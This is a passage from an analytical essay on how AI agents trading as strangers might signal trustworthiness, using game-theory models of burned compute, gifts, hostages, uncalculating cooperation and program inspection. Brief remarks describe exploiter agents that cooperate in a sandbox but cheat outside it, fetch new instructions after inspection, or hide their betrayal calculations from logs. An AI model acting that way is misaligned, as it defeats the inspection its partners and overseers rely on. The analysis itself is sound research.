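In a message to Clayton and a cryptography mailing list, Back (2004) objected that these calculations ignored schemes that require work only for introductions. Dwork and Naor had similarly let each user exempt a list of frequent correspondents. Laurie and Clayton expected such hybrids to be complex and fragile, but the objection seems fair, and it applies even more to AI agents than to email, since an agent most needs a signal when it first meets a stranger. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using existing spam filters to target the work at spam. The amount of work would then differ by type of sender, but only as reliably as the filter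 could already tell the types apart, and the data agent has no filter for exploiters.

### The same price for both types

Proof of work may deter spam because an honest message is worth more to its sender than a spam message is to a spammer. In a trade between strangers, however, a dishonest party usually gains at least as much from being trusted as an honest one does.

Suppose two agents can each burn compute worth k where the other can see it, and then play a single full-stakes round with the payoffs from Yoder and Haynes's experiment. Each type's best outcome is worth 1, mutual defection is worth 0.33, and being cheated is worth 0. Suppose also that cooperators burn compute, exploiters don't, and cooperators cooperate only with partners that have burned it.

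With probability t, the partner is a cooperator, and burning raises the round's payoff from 1/3 to 1. A cooperator gets its 1 by cooperating and an exploiter gets its 1 by cheating, but the gain is the same 2/3. If the partner is an exploiter, burning brings nothing. On average, then:

- a cooperator burns if k is less than 2t/3
- an exploiter burns if k is less than 2t/3

Any compute requirement high enough to deter exploiters also deters cooperators. At exactly 2t/3, both types are indifferent between spending the compute and not, so the signal would distinguish them only if every cooperator happened to spend it and every exploiter happened not to.

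An unsecured first act avoids this problem because the two types give up different amounts by performing it. The table compares it with burning compute at t = 1/3, when the first job is as large as the second.

| | Cost to a cooperator | Cost to an exploiter | Gain from being trusted, either type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating first | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Burning compute worth 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
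| Burning compute worth 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A cooperator recovers part of what it spends on a first job when its partner also cooperates, but neither cooperators nor defectors get anything back from compute they deliberately waste.

A partly honest signal doesn't last either. If half the exploiters also burn compute, an exploiter still gains 0.22 from burning, because it cheats every cooperator that trusts it. A cooperator now gains only 0.11, because some of the partners that burned will cheat it. If the burned compute were worth 0.15, cooperators would stop burning, and exploiters would continue until nobody trusted the signal.

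With the two firms' payoffs, burning compute is an even worse signal of cooperativeness, because an exploiter gains twice as much from trust as a cooperator does. At t = 0.4, a cooperator will burn up to 0.4 units and an exploiter up to 0.8. A data agent that sees a partner burn 0.6 units should treat this as a warning, because only an exploiter would burn that much. Once data agents reacted this way, exploiters would have no reason to burn compute either.

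Proof of work can still limit how many messages an agent sends, as it was meant to do for email. An exploiter that contacts 10,000 agents to find one careless victim gains very little from each attempt, so even a small puzzle could make the search not worth the compute. Requiring a puzzle for each new name can also limit how many names an agent creates. In both cases, the agents that solve the puzzles may still be exploiters.

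### Burning compute before a long relationship

Spending compute can separate patient agents from impatient cheats if the agents expect a long series of deals, because the patient agents then gain more from being trusted. In Lie-Panis and Hilbe's example of an upfront investment, the investment that separates them is between 0.25 and 1.5 times what an agent gains each time a partner trusts it.

Burned compute fits this window only if repaying already costs 0.5, because burning compute doesn't lower the cost of repaying. The investment did lower it, from 0.9 to 0.5, and at 0.9 even the patient agents would have cheated. If repaying already costs 0.5, the burn would show only that an agent is patient, as the investment did.

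The window also depends on the assumption that an exploiter finds only one victim before other agents learn of the cheating. An agent that intends to do the work can take on only a limited number of jobs at once, but an exploiter can accept any number because it won't do them. Each victim is worth 0.25 to an impatient exploiter at the time of burning. If it can cheat more than six partners at once, it gains more than 1.5, the most that a patient agent with one job at a time would burn.

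A puzzle addressed to a single partner, like Back's, prevents an exploiter from showing everyone the same proof of spent compute. This works if the same two agents then keep trading. If every partner is new, an honest agent has to spend compute again for each one, and the problem is the same as in a single deal.

### How fast a fixed signal goes out of date

Designers of a signal might ask for a fixed task, such as answering 1,000 difficult science questions correctly, because an ordinary agent can do it and a partner can check the answers against a key. But the cost of such tasks is falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

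Suppose a task costs 1.5 today, the most that a patient agent will pay. It stops deterring impatient exploiters when its cost reaches 0.25, one sixth of the starting value. At 13-fold a year, that takes

ln 6 / ln 13 ≈ 0.70 years, or a little over eight months.

A more cautious designer might start at 0.61, which leaves the same proportional margin on both sides. That signal would last about four months.

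Other estimates of the fall in cost vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of passing a mathematics benchmark fell 3.2-fold a year for AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500.

| Fall in cost per year | Time for the signal to fall from 1.5 to 0.25 |
|---|---|
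| 3.2-fold | 18 months |
| 5-fold | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 9 months |
| 13-fold | 8 months |
| 24.5-fold | 7 months |

Agents also don't all get cheaper methods at the same time. An exploiter with this month's model might do the task for a small fraction of what it costs a cooperator whose owner hasn't upgraded for a year. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so an exploiter can soon use a home computer for a task that once took an expensive model.

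These figures measure the cost of a given capability, but a signal doesn't have to demonstrate a capability. Much of the fall in cost comes from better models that need fewer operations for the same answer, and those improvements don't make hash puzzles faster to solve. If puzzles did get 13 times cheaper in a year, the receiver could restore the original cost by requiring just under four more zero bits. In one version of Hashcash, the receiver issues the puzzle and sets its difficulty, so no outside authority has to make the change. A fee set in money wouldn't need this adjustment.

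The value of the deals may also change. If the translation agent can do in a minute what used to take an hour, a translated manual is probably worth less too, and a signal made of similar work could lose value about as fast as the deal it is meant to protect. The eight-month figure therefore applies to a fixed task and deals of constant value. It shows how often someone would have to check how much work the signal should require, and agents that meet as strangers would need to agree on the new amount.

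### Burning is cheaper for some than for others

Even a well-priced signal is easier for some agents to afford than for others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1,200 a second. A burn of $1,000 would be a serious expense for a translator who runs one agent from home, but Anthropic spent that much in less than a second, on average. A large burn is therefore mostly evidence of a large budget, because a signal is evidence of whatever makes it easier to send, as Spence found with education.

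The upper limit of the 0.25 to 1.5 window is six times the lower one, so the window closes if the burden of burning compute is less than a sixth as large for an exploiter as for a cooperator. Laurie and Clayton mention a puzzle that took 10 seconds on a desktop computer and an hour or more on a Palm Pilot handheld. If the burden is proportional to solving time, it differs by a factor of at least 360. Puzzles that depend on memory speed reduce that factor to about 4, which would leave a window of 1 to 1.5, measured by the burden on the slowest cooperators. Even then, the burden would still differ between rich and poor owners, whichever puzzle is used.

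Stolen compute makes puzzles favour exploiters, because an agent's owner who is willing to run puzzles on hijacked machines is probably also willing to cheat a trading partner. Laurie and Clayton pointed out that a virus could solve puzzles at low priority in the background, where neither the machine's owner nor anyone else would be likely to notice. The trading partner would still receive a valid solution.

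An owner with idle machines also gives up almost nothing by spending compute. Back warned that an attacker might spend a year preparing solutions and use them all on the same day. The receiver can prevent this by sending a fresh puzzle or by including something in the puzzle that nobody knew in advance, such as that week's lottery numbers. These measures prevent stockpiling, but an agent can still solve the puzzle on a processor that would otherwise be idle.

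Dwork and Naor regretted that their puzzles served no other purpose and hoped for a version that did. Others later designed puzzles whose results can be reused, which would save electricity. But if the translation agent needed the result anyway, it sacrifices less than it appears to, and possibly nothing. If the result benefits the data agent instead, the translation agent still makes the full sacrifice, and the work is useful. That is better than solving a useless puzzle, although in a single deal a gift of fixed value still requires the same sacrifice from a cooperator as from an exploiter.

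### Spending that the partner can't check

Hash puzzle solutions take almost no effort to check, but most of what an AI agent spends compute on is harder to verify. If the translation agent writes that it ran a large model for six hours to prepare its offer, the data agent sees only the offer. It could repeat the work to see how long it takes, but that would use as much compute as the translation agent claims to have used. An exploiter can make the same claim after ten seconds of work, so without proof of the computation, the claim doesn't help the data agent tell the two apart. The same problem applies to agents that show a partner how long they have deliberated.

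A valid puzzle solution shows only that some processor probably did a certain amount of work. It doesn't show who paid for the computing or whether the machine's owner had a better use for it. A partner would have to learn both from another source to know how much the agent gave up by solving the puzzle.

### What happened to the cover letter

Economists have watched cover letters go from a signal that took effort to one that takes almost none. Before language models, a freelancer had to read the job advertisement and write a letter that fitted it, and employers used the letter to judge who was worth hiring. AI tools can now write such a letter in seconds. The evidence concerns ability, and nobody has measured whether a cover letter shows that its writer is cooperative, but this is the best available record of how receivers respond when a signal becomes easy to produce.

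In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. They had a language model score each application from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it fitted the job, and used click records to estimate how long the worker had spent on the application. The table's later figures come from jobs posted after March 2024, except the number of applications, which covers the whole period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

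| | Before ChatGPT | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the application | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Value of a better-tailored application | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row shows the price cut that would have helped a worker as much as a score one standard deviation higher, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By this measure, an application that took a minute and a half was worth about $26, which fits the earlier finding that a signal doesn't have to demand much of the sender. Effort worked as a signal because workers who put in more of it tended to do the job well. Before language models, workers who spent more time wrote better-fitting letters, and among those hired, more effort predicted a completed job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, more time went with a lower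 score, and after language models spread, scores stopped predicting how the job would turn out.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the earlier market to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing. Employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Total gains from trade would fall by only about 1%. Employers would be about as well off as before, because lower pay would make up for weaker workers. Most of the loss would fall on workers, especially able ones who could no longer justify higher pay.

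Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of the platform's writing tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million bids. The tool made letters fit the job much better, especially for workers whose earlier letters had been the most generic. The correlation between how well a letter fit the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell most for experienced employers, who may have noticed sooner that letters had changed.

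Workers wrote only about 17% of letters with the tool, yet letters written without it also lost value. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so they had to discount every well-tailored letter. Some of the other letters may have had help from GPT-4, which had come out a month earlier. A burned-compute signal could fail in the same way. After meeting just a few exploiters with free compute, the data agent would have reason to discount the burns of agents that had really paid for their compute.

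After the tool arrived, the correlation between employers' replies and a worker's reputation score on the platform rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could see of workers' backgrounds, including their reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. The two studies used different samples and measures, but together they suggest that employers turned to the evidence they still had, even though it was a weak guide to ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the few months they studied.

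Signals that become easier to produce don't always become less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged the writers' expertise. On average, writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made evaluators more interested in more expensive evidence, such as background checks. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately.

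In their model, how accurately evaluators can identify experts depends on how the boost from AI varies with expertise. If AI helps everyone about equally, or helps weaker candidates somewhat more, experts become harder to pick out. Accuracy improves if experts gain much more than others. It also improves if they gain much less, because an evaluator who knows this can treat an impressive pitch as a bad sign. For burned compute, the question is therefore whether cooperators can get it more cheaply than exploiters. There is no obvious reason why they should, and theft gives exploiters the advantage.

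### When imitation gets cheaper

Making a signal easier to fake can also make it more expensive for honest senders. In Spence's example, a good job is worth an extra 1, and y units of education cost the weaker worker y and the able worker y/2. Education of just over 1 separates them and costs the able worker about 0.5. Suppose an AI tool lowers the weaker worker's cost to 0.6y, and the able worker doesn't use it. The required education rises to about 1.67, which costs the able worker about 0.83. If the weaker worker's cost falls to 0.5y, the two costs are equal and no amount of education separates them.

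*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers can't tell the difference. In the model's separating outcome, employers can still infer each worker's ability, but purchases by weaker workers raise the standard that stronger ones must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers work harder than they did before it existed. All workers pay the same price for AI output, but the model assumes they differ slightly in how well they use it, which rules out other outcomes. In education, where the submitted work has no value except as a signal, AI leaves most workers worse off in this outcome and none better off, and any overall gain goes to the AI industry.

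*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds AI companies that choose what their tools can do and what to charge. The tools save less able people more effort, so a slightly better letter is no longer evidence of ability. An able person has to produce a much better one to stand out. When the effort and expense outweigh the benefit of being recognized, able and less able people can send the same letter. A company can profit by improving its tool for less able customers, because abler ones then have to buy more help to stay ahead. Firms that sell compute would similarly benefit if agents customarily wasted it to win trust.

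The remedies in these models are hard to apply to AI agents. Cetemen and Ozdenoren consider watermarks, hidden marks that let an employer recognise AI output and pay only for a person's own work. They caution that other researchers have shown that a determined user can remove them. Even permanent watermarks wouldn't distinguish cooperators from exploiters among AI agents, because both send AI output.

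In Vaccari's model, able people can also turn to evidence that AI can't easily produce for them, such as a supervised work trial. But an exploiter can cooperate while someone is watching, so such a trial would show that the translation agent can translate but not that it will deliver once it has the data.

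## Signals that an exploiter finds harder to send

Burning compute on a hash puzzle is as easy for an exploiter as for a cooperator, but other signals are harder for an exploiter to send. An agent can help a partner whose welfare matters to it, put work into a relationship it means to continue, hand over something it would lose by cheating, or agree to a deal without working out what it could gain by cheating. Exploiters can fake all of these, though doing so is often harder than solving a hash puzzle. A partner that can read or run the agent's program may not need a signal.

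### Helping a partner you have a stake in

Among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters in Australia's Western Desert, women share the small animals they catch until everyone at the camp has about the same amount of meat. The best hunters give away most of their catch and don't get a larger share later in return. But women who share generously tend to hunt with other generous women. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a woman who gives away meat she could have kept is signaling that she has a *stake* in the others, meaning that she does better when they do.

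The model has two stages. First, a sender can help a receiver, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises the receiver's by b. The receiver then decides whether to trust the sender, and a trusted sender either repays or cheats. Both get P if there is no trust and R if the sender repays. If the sender cheats, it gets T and the receiver gets S. The sender also counts a fraction V of everything the receiver gets as its own gain. This fraction, called the sender's stake, runs from 1 (the receiver's gains matter as much as its own) through 0 (indifference) to −1 (the receiver's losses please it as much as its own gains).

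A sender reciprocates if R + VR is more than T + VS, which simplifies to V > (T − R)/(R − S). In the two firms' trust game, R is 2, T is 3 and S is 0, so the threshold is one half. A translation agent that values the data firm's gains more than half as much as its own will send the manual.

Helping is an honest signal if it is worth the cost to a sender that would repay, with stake V₁, and not to one that would cheat, with stake V₂:

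**V₁(b + R − P) + (R − P) > c > V₂(b + S − P) + (T − P)**

Each side of the formula adds the sender's own gain from being trusted to its share of the receiver's gain or loss. The next table applies the formula to the two firms and shows the most that different senders would pay to help if helping earned them trust.

| Sender's stake | Once trusted | Help worth 0 to the partner | Help worth 1 | Help worth 2 |
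|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Cheats | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0 | Cheats | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | Cheats | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | Repays | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | Repays | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Help that is useless to the partner has the same defect as burned compute, and a hostile sender would give up the most to send it. Help worth 1 unit to the partner separates the types if the sender gives up slightly more than 2 units to provide it, and help worth 2 units separates them if the sender gives up about 2.5. An exploiter is more reluctant to give this up because it cares less about the partner's gain, or not at all.

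The sender gives up more than 2 units to win trust in a deal that brings it 1, which is worthwhile only if it also values its partner's gain. An agent that keeps its promises but doesn't otherwise care about the data firm would give up no more than 1, so this signal identifies agents with a stake in the firm's welfare but misses those that are merely honest.

A useless gift can work as a signal when the sender has less to gain by cheating. If cheating yielded 2.5 instead of 3, a sender with a stake of 0.8 would give up as much as 1.8 to send a useless gift, while an indifferent sender would give up at most 1.5. But a sender with a stake of −0.5 would give up as much as 2, so the useless gift still fails if some senders are hostile.

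Whether helping works as a signal also depends on the kind of deal that follows. Barclay and colleagues compare four kinds, with examples from camp and village life.

| Game | Best choice for a trusted, indifferent sender | For the receiver, being cheated is | Example | Helping as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cheat | Worse than no deal | Leaving a small child with a campmate | Works, at a price that rises with the temptation |
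| Stag hunt | Repay | Worse than no deal | Ambushing a large animal together | Works cheaply |
| Harmony game | Repay | Better than no deal | Putting out a village fire | Works cheaply |
| Snowdrift game | Cheat | Better than no deal | Relying on others to gather firewood | Rarely works |

In the snowdrift game, the receiver has little reason to ask for a signal, because trusting a cheat still leaves it better off than making no deal. A sender with a small stake also has little reason not to cheat a partner that still gains from the deal, so deterring it often takes a larger sacrifice than honest senders will make. In the stag hunt and the harmony game, only a hostile sender would cheat, so signals are needed only if some senders are hostile.

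In most models of signalled intentions, the cooperator's reward comes from later dealings. This one works for two agents that meet once, but the cooperator needs a stake in its partner's success. For example, the translation firm might sell manuals for the data firm's products and lose business if the data firm struggled, or its owner might have instructed the agent to give weight to its partners' interests.

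An exploiter can fake a stake only if helping takes it little effort, as when it has idle capacity, or if it stands to gain a lot by cheating. An exploiter that can resell the cleaned data to ten buyers gains far more than 3 from cheating, so it would give even the amount of help that deters ordinary exploiters. Even honest help is evidence about only one relationship at one time. An agent that helped another firm last year may have no stake in the data firm today.

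### Gifts, and work that is useless elsewhere

An agent that does not care about its partner may still intend to stay with it. The economist Colin Camerer argued in 1988 that gifts can signal a willingness to invest in a relationship. In 1997, Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod showed that a custom of exchanging gifts at the start of each new partnership can sustain cooperation among strangers who know nothing about each other's past.

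Suppose partners play the two firms' prisoner's dilemma round after round with a discount factor of 0.8, and either can leave at any time for a new partner that has no record of its conduct. Without gifts, an exploiter can take 3 units from one partner after another. Now suppose that nobody cooperates with a new partner until both have given a gift that costs the giver g and is worth v to the recipient.

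- Cooperating with the present partner for good is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10.
- Cheating now and settling down with a new partner is worth 3 + 0.8 × (10 − g + v).

An agent therefore gains nothing by cheating if g − v is at least 1.25. A gift that costs 2 and is worth 0.5 is enough, but one that costs 2 and is worth 1 is not. An agent that stays gives one gift, while one that keeps cheating must give one to each new partner. The cheater also receives a gift each time, and the more that gift is worth, the more it offsets the one the cheater gave. Barclay and colleagues mention models of courtship in which suitors who intend to stay likewise give costly but useless presents.

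Help was a better sign that the sender had a stake in the receiver's welfare when the receiver gained more from it. That help went one way, from a sender that cared about the receiver. Gifts exchanged between strangers are different because an exploiter receives them too.

AI agents have a further problem with gifts because most of what they make is easy to copy. A market report that takes 2 units of resources to write takes almost none to send to the next thousand partners. A serial cheat would then have to produce only one gift, just as an honest agent does.

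An exploiter that moves between partners gains less from an investment that is useful with only one of them. The translation agent could, for example, build a glossary of the data firm's product names and house style. Suppose this takes 3 units of resources and saves 1 unit on every job for that firm. After ten jobs the agent is 7 units ahead, but if it leaves after the first it has lost 2. The upfront investment in Lie-Panis and Hilbe's model made an agent better at repaying every partner, whereas the glossary is useful only for the data firm's jobs.

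The same feature lets the data firm demand better terms once the glossary exists. The translation agent will accept up to 1 unit less per job before switching to a new client, for which it has no glossary, becomes equally attractive. A cooperator may therefore hesitate to make such an investment until it trusts the partner.

An exploiter can fake the investment with a glossary that only looks specific to the data firm. It might generate one from a template in seconds, or reuse most of it for the firm's competitors, and the data agent would have trouble noticing either. Even a genuine glossary shows only that the agent has a reason to stay, and that reason is no longer enough if the data firm sends it something worth more than all their future business.

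### Hostages and who holds them

In medieval diplomacy, a ruler might send a relative to live with another ruler as security for a treaty. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1983 that firms do something similar when courts enforce their contracts poorly. Each firm puts at risk something it values, which it loses if it breaks the agreement.

Suppose the translation agent gives the data agent a hostage that the translation agent values at 1.5 units. If it then keeps the data without repaying, it ends with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 units instead of the 2 it would get by repaying, so even an exploiter will repay. An agent that keeps its word gets the hostage back, so only an agent that planned to cheat expects to lose anything by giving one.

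Without an enforcer, the partner has to hold the hostage, and the partner may be an exploiter too. If the hostage is worth w to the data agent, keeping it and never delivering brings the data agent 1 + w, while delivering and returning it brings 2. A data agent that cares only about its own units will therefore keep any hostage worth more than 1 to it and not deliver. Once the manual has arrived, it gains by keeping even a less valuable hostage. The best hostage is therefore valuable to the giver but worthless to the holder. Williamson's example was a king who loves two daughters equally and would do better to send the less beautiful one, since her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

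Even if a hostage is worthless to its holder, the holder can threaten to destroy it unless the owner pays. If each agent holds a hostage from the other, each can answer such a threat in kind. But nobody enforces the swap of hostages either, so the agent that hands over its hostage first risks getting nothing in return, which is the kind of risk the hostages were meant to remove. The agents could limit this risk by swapping small hostages before larger ones, just as they might start with small jobs.

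Software makes a poor hostage because an agent that hands over a file can keep a copy, so it loses nothing if its partner deletes the file. A secret that would harm its owner if published is a better hostage, but the holder can keep a copy after returning it, which leaves the owner exposed long after the deal ends. Digital money that moves only when both agents sign would avoid both problems, but the software that locks it would be enforcing the agreement.

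A hostage's value is also easy to exaggerate. The translation agent could hand over the password to an account it was about to close. What matters is the hostage's value to the giver, but the data agent can more easily judge its value to itself, which should be close to zero.

### Cooperating without looking

If someone asks two colleagues to proofread a paper, one might agree at once while the other first asks how long it is. Most people would rely more on the colleague who agreed at once, even if both end up helping. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the *envelope game*.

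At the start of each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope that contains the gain from cheating in that round. The gain is low with probability p and high otherwise. Player 1 decides whether to open the envelope and then whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees both decisions and either stays or leaves. If player 2 stays, another round follows with probability w.

Cooperation brings player 1 an amount a and player 2 an amount b. Cheating brings player 1 the low gain, c_l, or the high gain, c_h, and both are larger than a. It costs player 2 so much that a partner that cheats only when the gain is high is worse than no partner. An agent that opens the envelope and still always cooperates must be willing to forgo even the high gain, which requires

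a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h

An agent that doesn't look can't tell when the high gain has come up, so only the average matters. If player 2 leaves any partner that looks, cooperating without looking is stable as long as

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

Suppose a and b are both 1, w and p are both 0.8, the low gain is 2, the high gain is 12, and player 2 loses 5 when cheated. Lasting cooperation is then worth 5 to each player. That is less than the high gain of 12 but more than the average gain of 4, so cooperation is stable only if player 1 doesn't look. The table gives the expected totals, with player 1's first.

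| Player 1 | Player 2 leaves after a look | Player 2 leaves only after being cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Looks and always cooperates | 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Looks and cheats when the gain is high | 3.2, −0.2 | 8.9, −0.6 |
| Always cheats | 4, −5 | 4, −5 |

An agent that doesn't look gives up information. An agent that would never cheat has no use for that information, so it loses nothing by sending the signal. For an agent waiting for the right moment to cheat, the information is worth the difference between 8.9 and 5. Számadó and colleagues showed that agents can signal honestly without losing anything, and this is an unusually clear case.

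Hoffman and colleagues simulated how such conduct might spread, from 10,000 random starting points for each of 50 values of a. Populations settled into one of three patterns, in which player 1 always cheated, cooperated without looking, or sometimes looked but always cooperated. Cooperating without looking survives only if enough partners leave after a look, about 68% of them with the numbers above. It also requires some chance of further deals, because in a single deal w is 0 and no agent in this model gives up even the low gain.

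The evidence that people use this signal is weaker than the theory. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, players chose whether to see the exact cost of cooperating before they decided, and in the other, the researchers measured how long players considered the cost. In both, players were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Players who cooperated without calculating were also trusted more than those who calculated first, and they proved more trustworthy.

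In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) later repeated 26 online experiments, testing one central result from each. Fourteen of those results replicated. The result from Jordan and colleagues did not, although the new sample of 1,826 was about two and a half times the original 735. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate it. The other findings from Jordan and colleagues may still be right, but they are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

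### When thinking it over lowers trust

For AI agents, the envelope game implies that visible deliberation can be a bad sign. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a partner may see it. If the translation agent's log contains an estimate of what it could earn by keeping the data, its decision to repay may have depended on that estimate. In the example above, player 2 loses an average of 0.2 a round with a partner that cooperates only when the gain from defecting is low, so player 2 should leave even after a round when that partner cooperated.

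This applies only to deliberation about whether to keep the deal. An agent that spends an hour translating a difficult passage gives its partner no reason to worry. In the experiments by Lang and colleagues, time to think made even signals that were easy to send more informative. But the researchers decided who had to wait, so a partner could learn nothing about a player from the delay.

An agent might share its reasoning to show a partner how much compute it used to consider the partner's offer. This could harm the agent, because the partner might see it considering whether to cheat.

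An AI agent can hide more easily than a person that it has considered what it would gain by betraying a partner. Hoffman and colleagues note that people who deliberate react more slowly, their pupils widen and their hearts beat faster, and some blush or stammer. An agent can calculate privately and then reply after whatever delay looks natural. Its owner can also do the calculation and give the agent only the resulting instruction. A log that shows the agent calculating the gains from betrayal is therefore fairly good evidence that it considered them, but a log without such a calculation is poor evidence that it didn't. If partners routinely left after seeing one, exploiters would stop writing their calculations down, and the agents that lost trust would mostly be those that weren't trying to conceal anything.

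### Inspecting the program instead

An AI agent might be able to read a trading partner's program or run a copy of it, whereas people can't inspect each other's minds. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models games in which one player can inspect the other in this way by giving up some of its payoff.

In one example, an investor has $100,000 and can let a company's AI manage it. If the AI does its job, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the two sides split. But the company can also instruct the AI to fake a malfunction, and keep all $150,000. The investor expects this and doesn't invest. The company then shares part of the AI's source code, which lets the investor pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do.

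Inspection makes cooperation possible but not certain. If the investor always checked, the company would always send an honest AI, so the investor would stop paying for checks and the company would go back to cheating. The two sides reach an equilibrium when each is indifferent between its options.

- Blind trust exposes the investor to a loss of $100,000, and a check costs $7,000. The investor is indifferent when the company cheats 7% of the time.
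- Cheating brings the company $150,000 if the investor doesn't check and nothing if it does, while honesty brings $25,000. The company is indifferent when the investor trusts blindly one time in six.

On average, the investor gains $16,250 and the company $25,000, whereas both would otherwise have gained nothing. Cheaper checks make cheating rarer but don't make checking more common. At $1,000 a check, the company would cheat 1% of the time and the investor would still check five times in six. If a check cost more than $20,000, it would no longer be worthwhile. In another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and the investor walks away without checking.

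The same calculation applies to the two firms. If the data agent can inspect its partner's program for 0.1 units, an exploitative owner will send a program that cheats 10% of the time, and the data agent will inspect half the time. The data agent then averages 1.8 units, compared with 1 if it stays out.

These results assume that the inspector learns exactly what the program will do. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a test run may not match the real one. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied an inspector that learns only how often a program will cooperate.

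In one trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if the robot cooperates, but Bob keeps the whole loan if it doesn't. Alice can inspect the robot first for $2,000. After paying for the inspection, she can't get that money back whether or not she lends, so she will lend to any robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, the rate at which she breaks even on the loan. Bob therefore has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often. But at that rate Alice can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't inspect, and she won't lend without inspecting.

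Inspection becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially, in a way the robot can't detect. In the paper's example, she can register her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Each side gains only $10,000 from cooperation, but the robot can steal no more than $25,000. If the robot cooperates less than 88.2% of the time, Alice prefers partial to full trust, and Bob earns less. He therefore usually sends a robot that cooperates at that rate, which leaves Alice enough profit to pay for inspections. About 8% of the time, he sends one that always steals. Alice sometimes inspects and sometimes gives partial trust without inspecting, and both she and Bob end up better off.

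A more general result in the same paper applies to the two firms. In games where the inspected agent sees the other's move before it acts, learning only the odds of what it will do never creates a better outcome for both sides. The translation agent sees the data arrive before it decides whether to repay, so the data agent would need to predict the actual decision and would gain nothing from knowing that its partner repays, say, 90% of the time.

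The translation agent's owner could allow this by making the program's random choices predictable, but that can be risky. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which Bob protects his profits with a password. If Alice can predict every choice his robot makes, she can predict the password too, so Bob refuses to deal with her. A firm may have equally good reasons to keep its agent's program private, so refusing inspection doesn't prove that the firm intends to cheat.

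Above all, inspection works only if the program the data agent examined is the one that will act. The 2023 model assumes that the AI either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. An exploiter that recognises a sandbox will cooperate there and cheat outside it. A program can also fetch new instructions after the inspection, or its owner can replace it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that two copies of a program are identical, but not which program is running on the translation firm's server. The maker of the server's chips might be able to vouch for that, but then the data agent would have to trust the chip maker.

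## How language-model agents make and answer first moves

The data agent can rarely inspect its partner's program, so it usually has to judge the partner by its conduct. What it can learn from that conduct depends on how often language models go first and whether those that do also reciprocate when a partner goes first. Researchers have measured both, mostly in games with hypothetical money.

### Models that go first

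In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing its own. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play this game and a trust game, each with six sets of payoffs. They ran every version 50 times in separate conversations. Each time, the model stated what it would do in either role and what it expected the other player to do. They then compared its answers with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment.

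They also trained two variants of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each. The "rational" variant's examples showed the choices of a player that cares only about its own payoff. The "moral" variant's examples showed the choices of a player that gives equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

| | Cooperates first, prisoner's dilemma | Repays cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Hands over money first, trust game | Repays, trust game |
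|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
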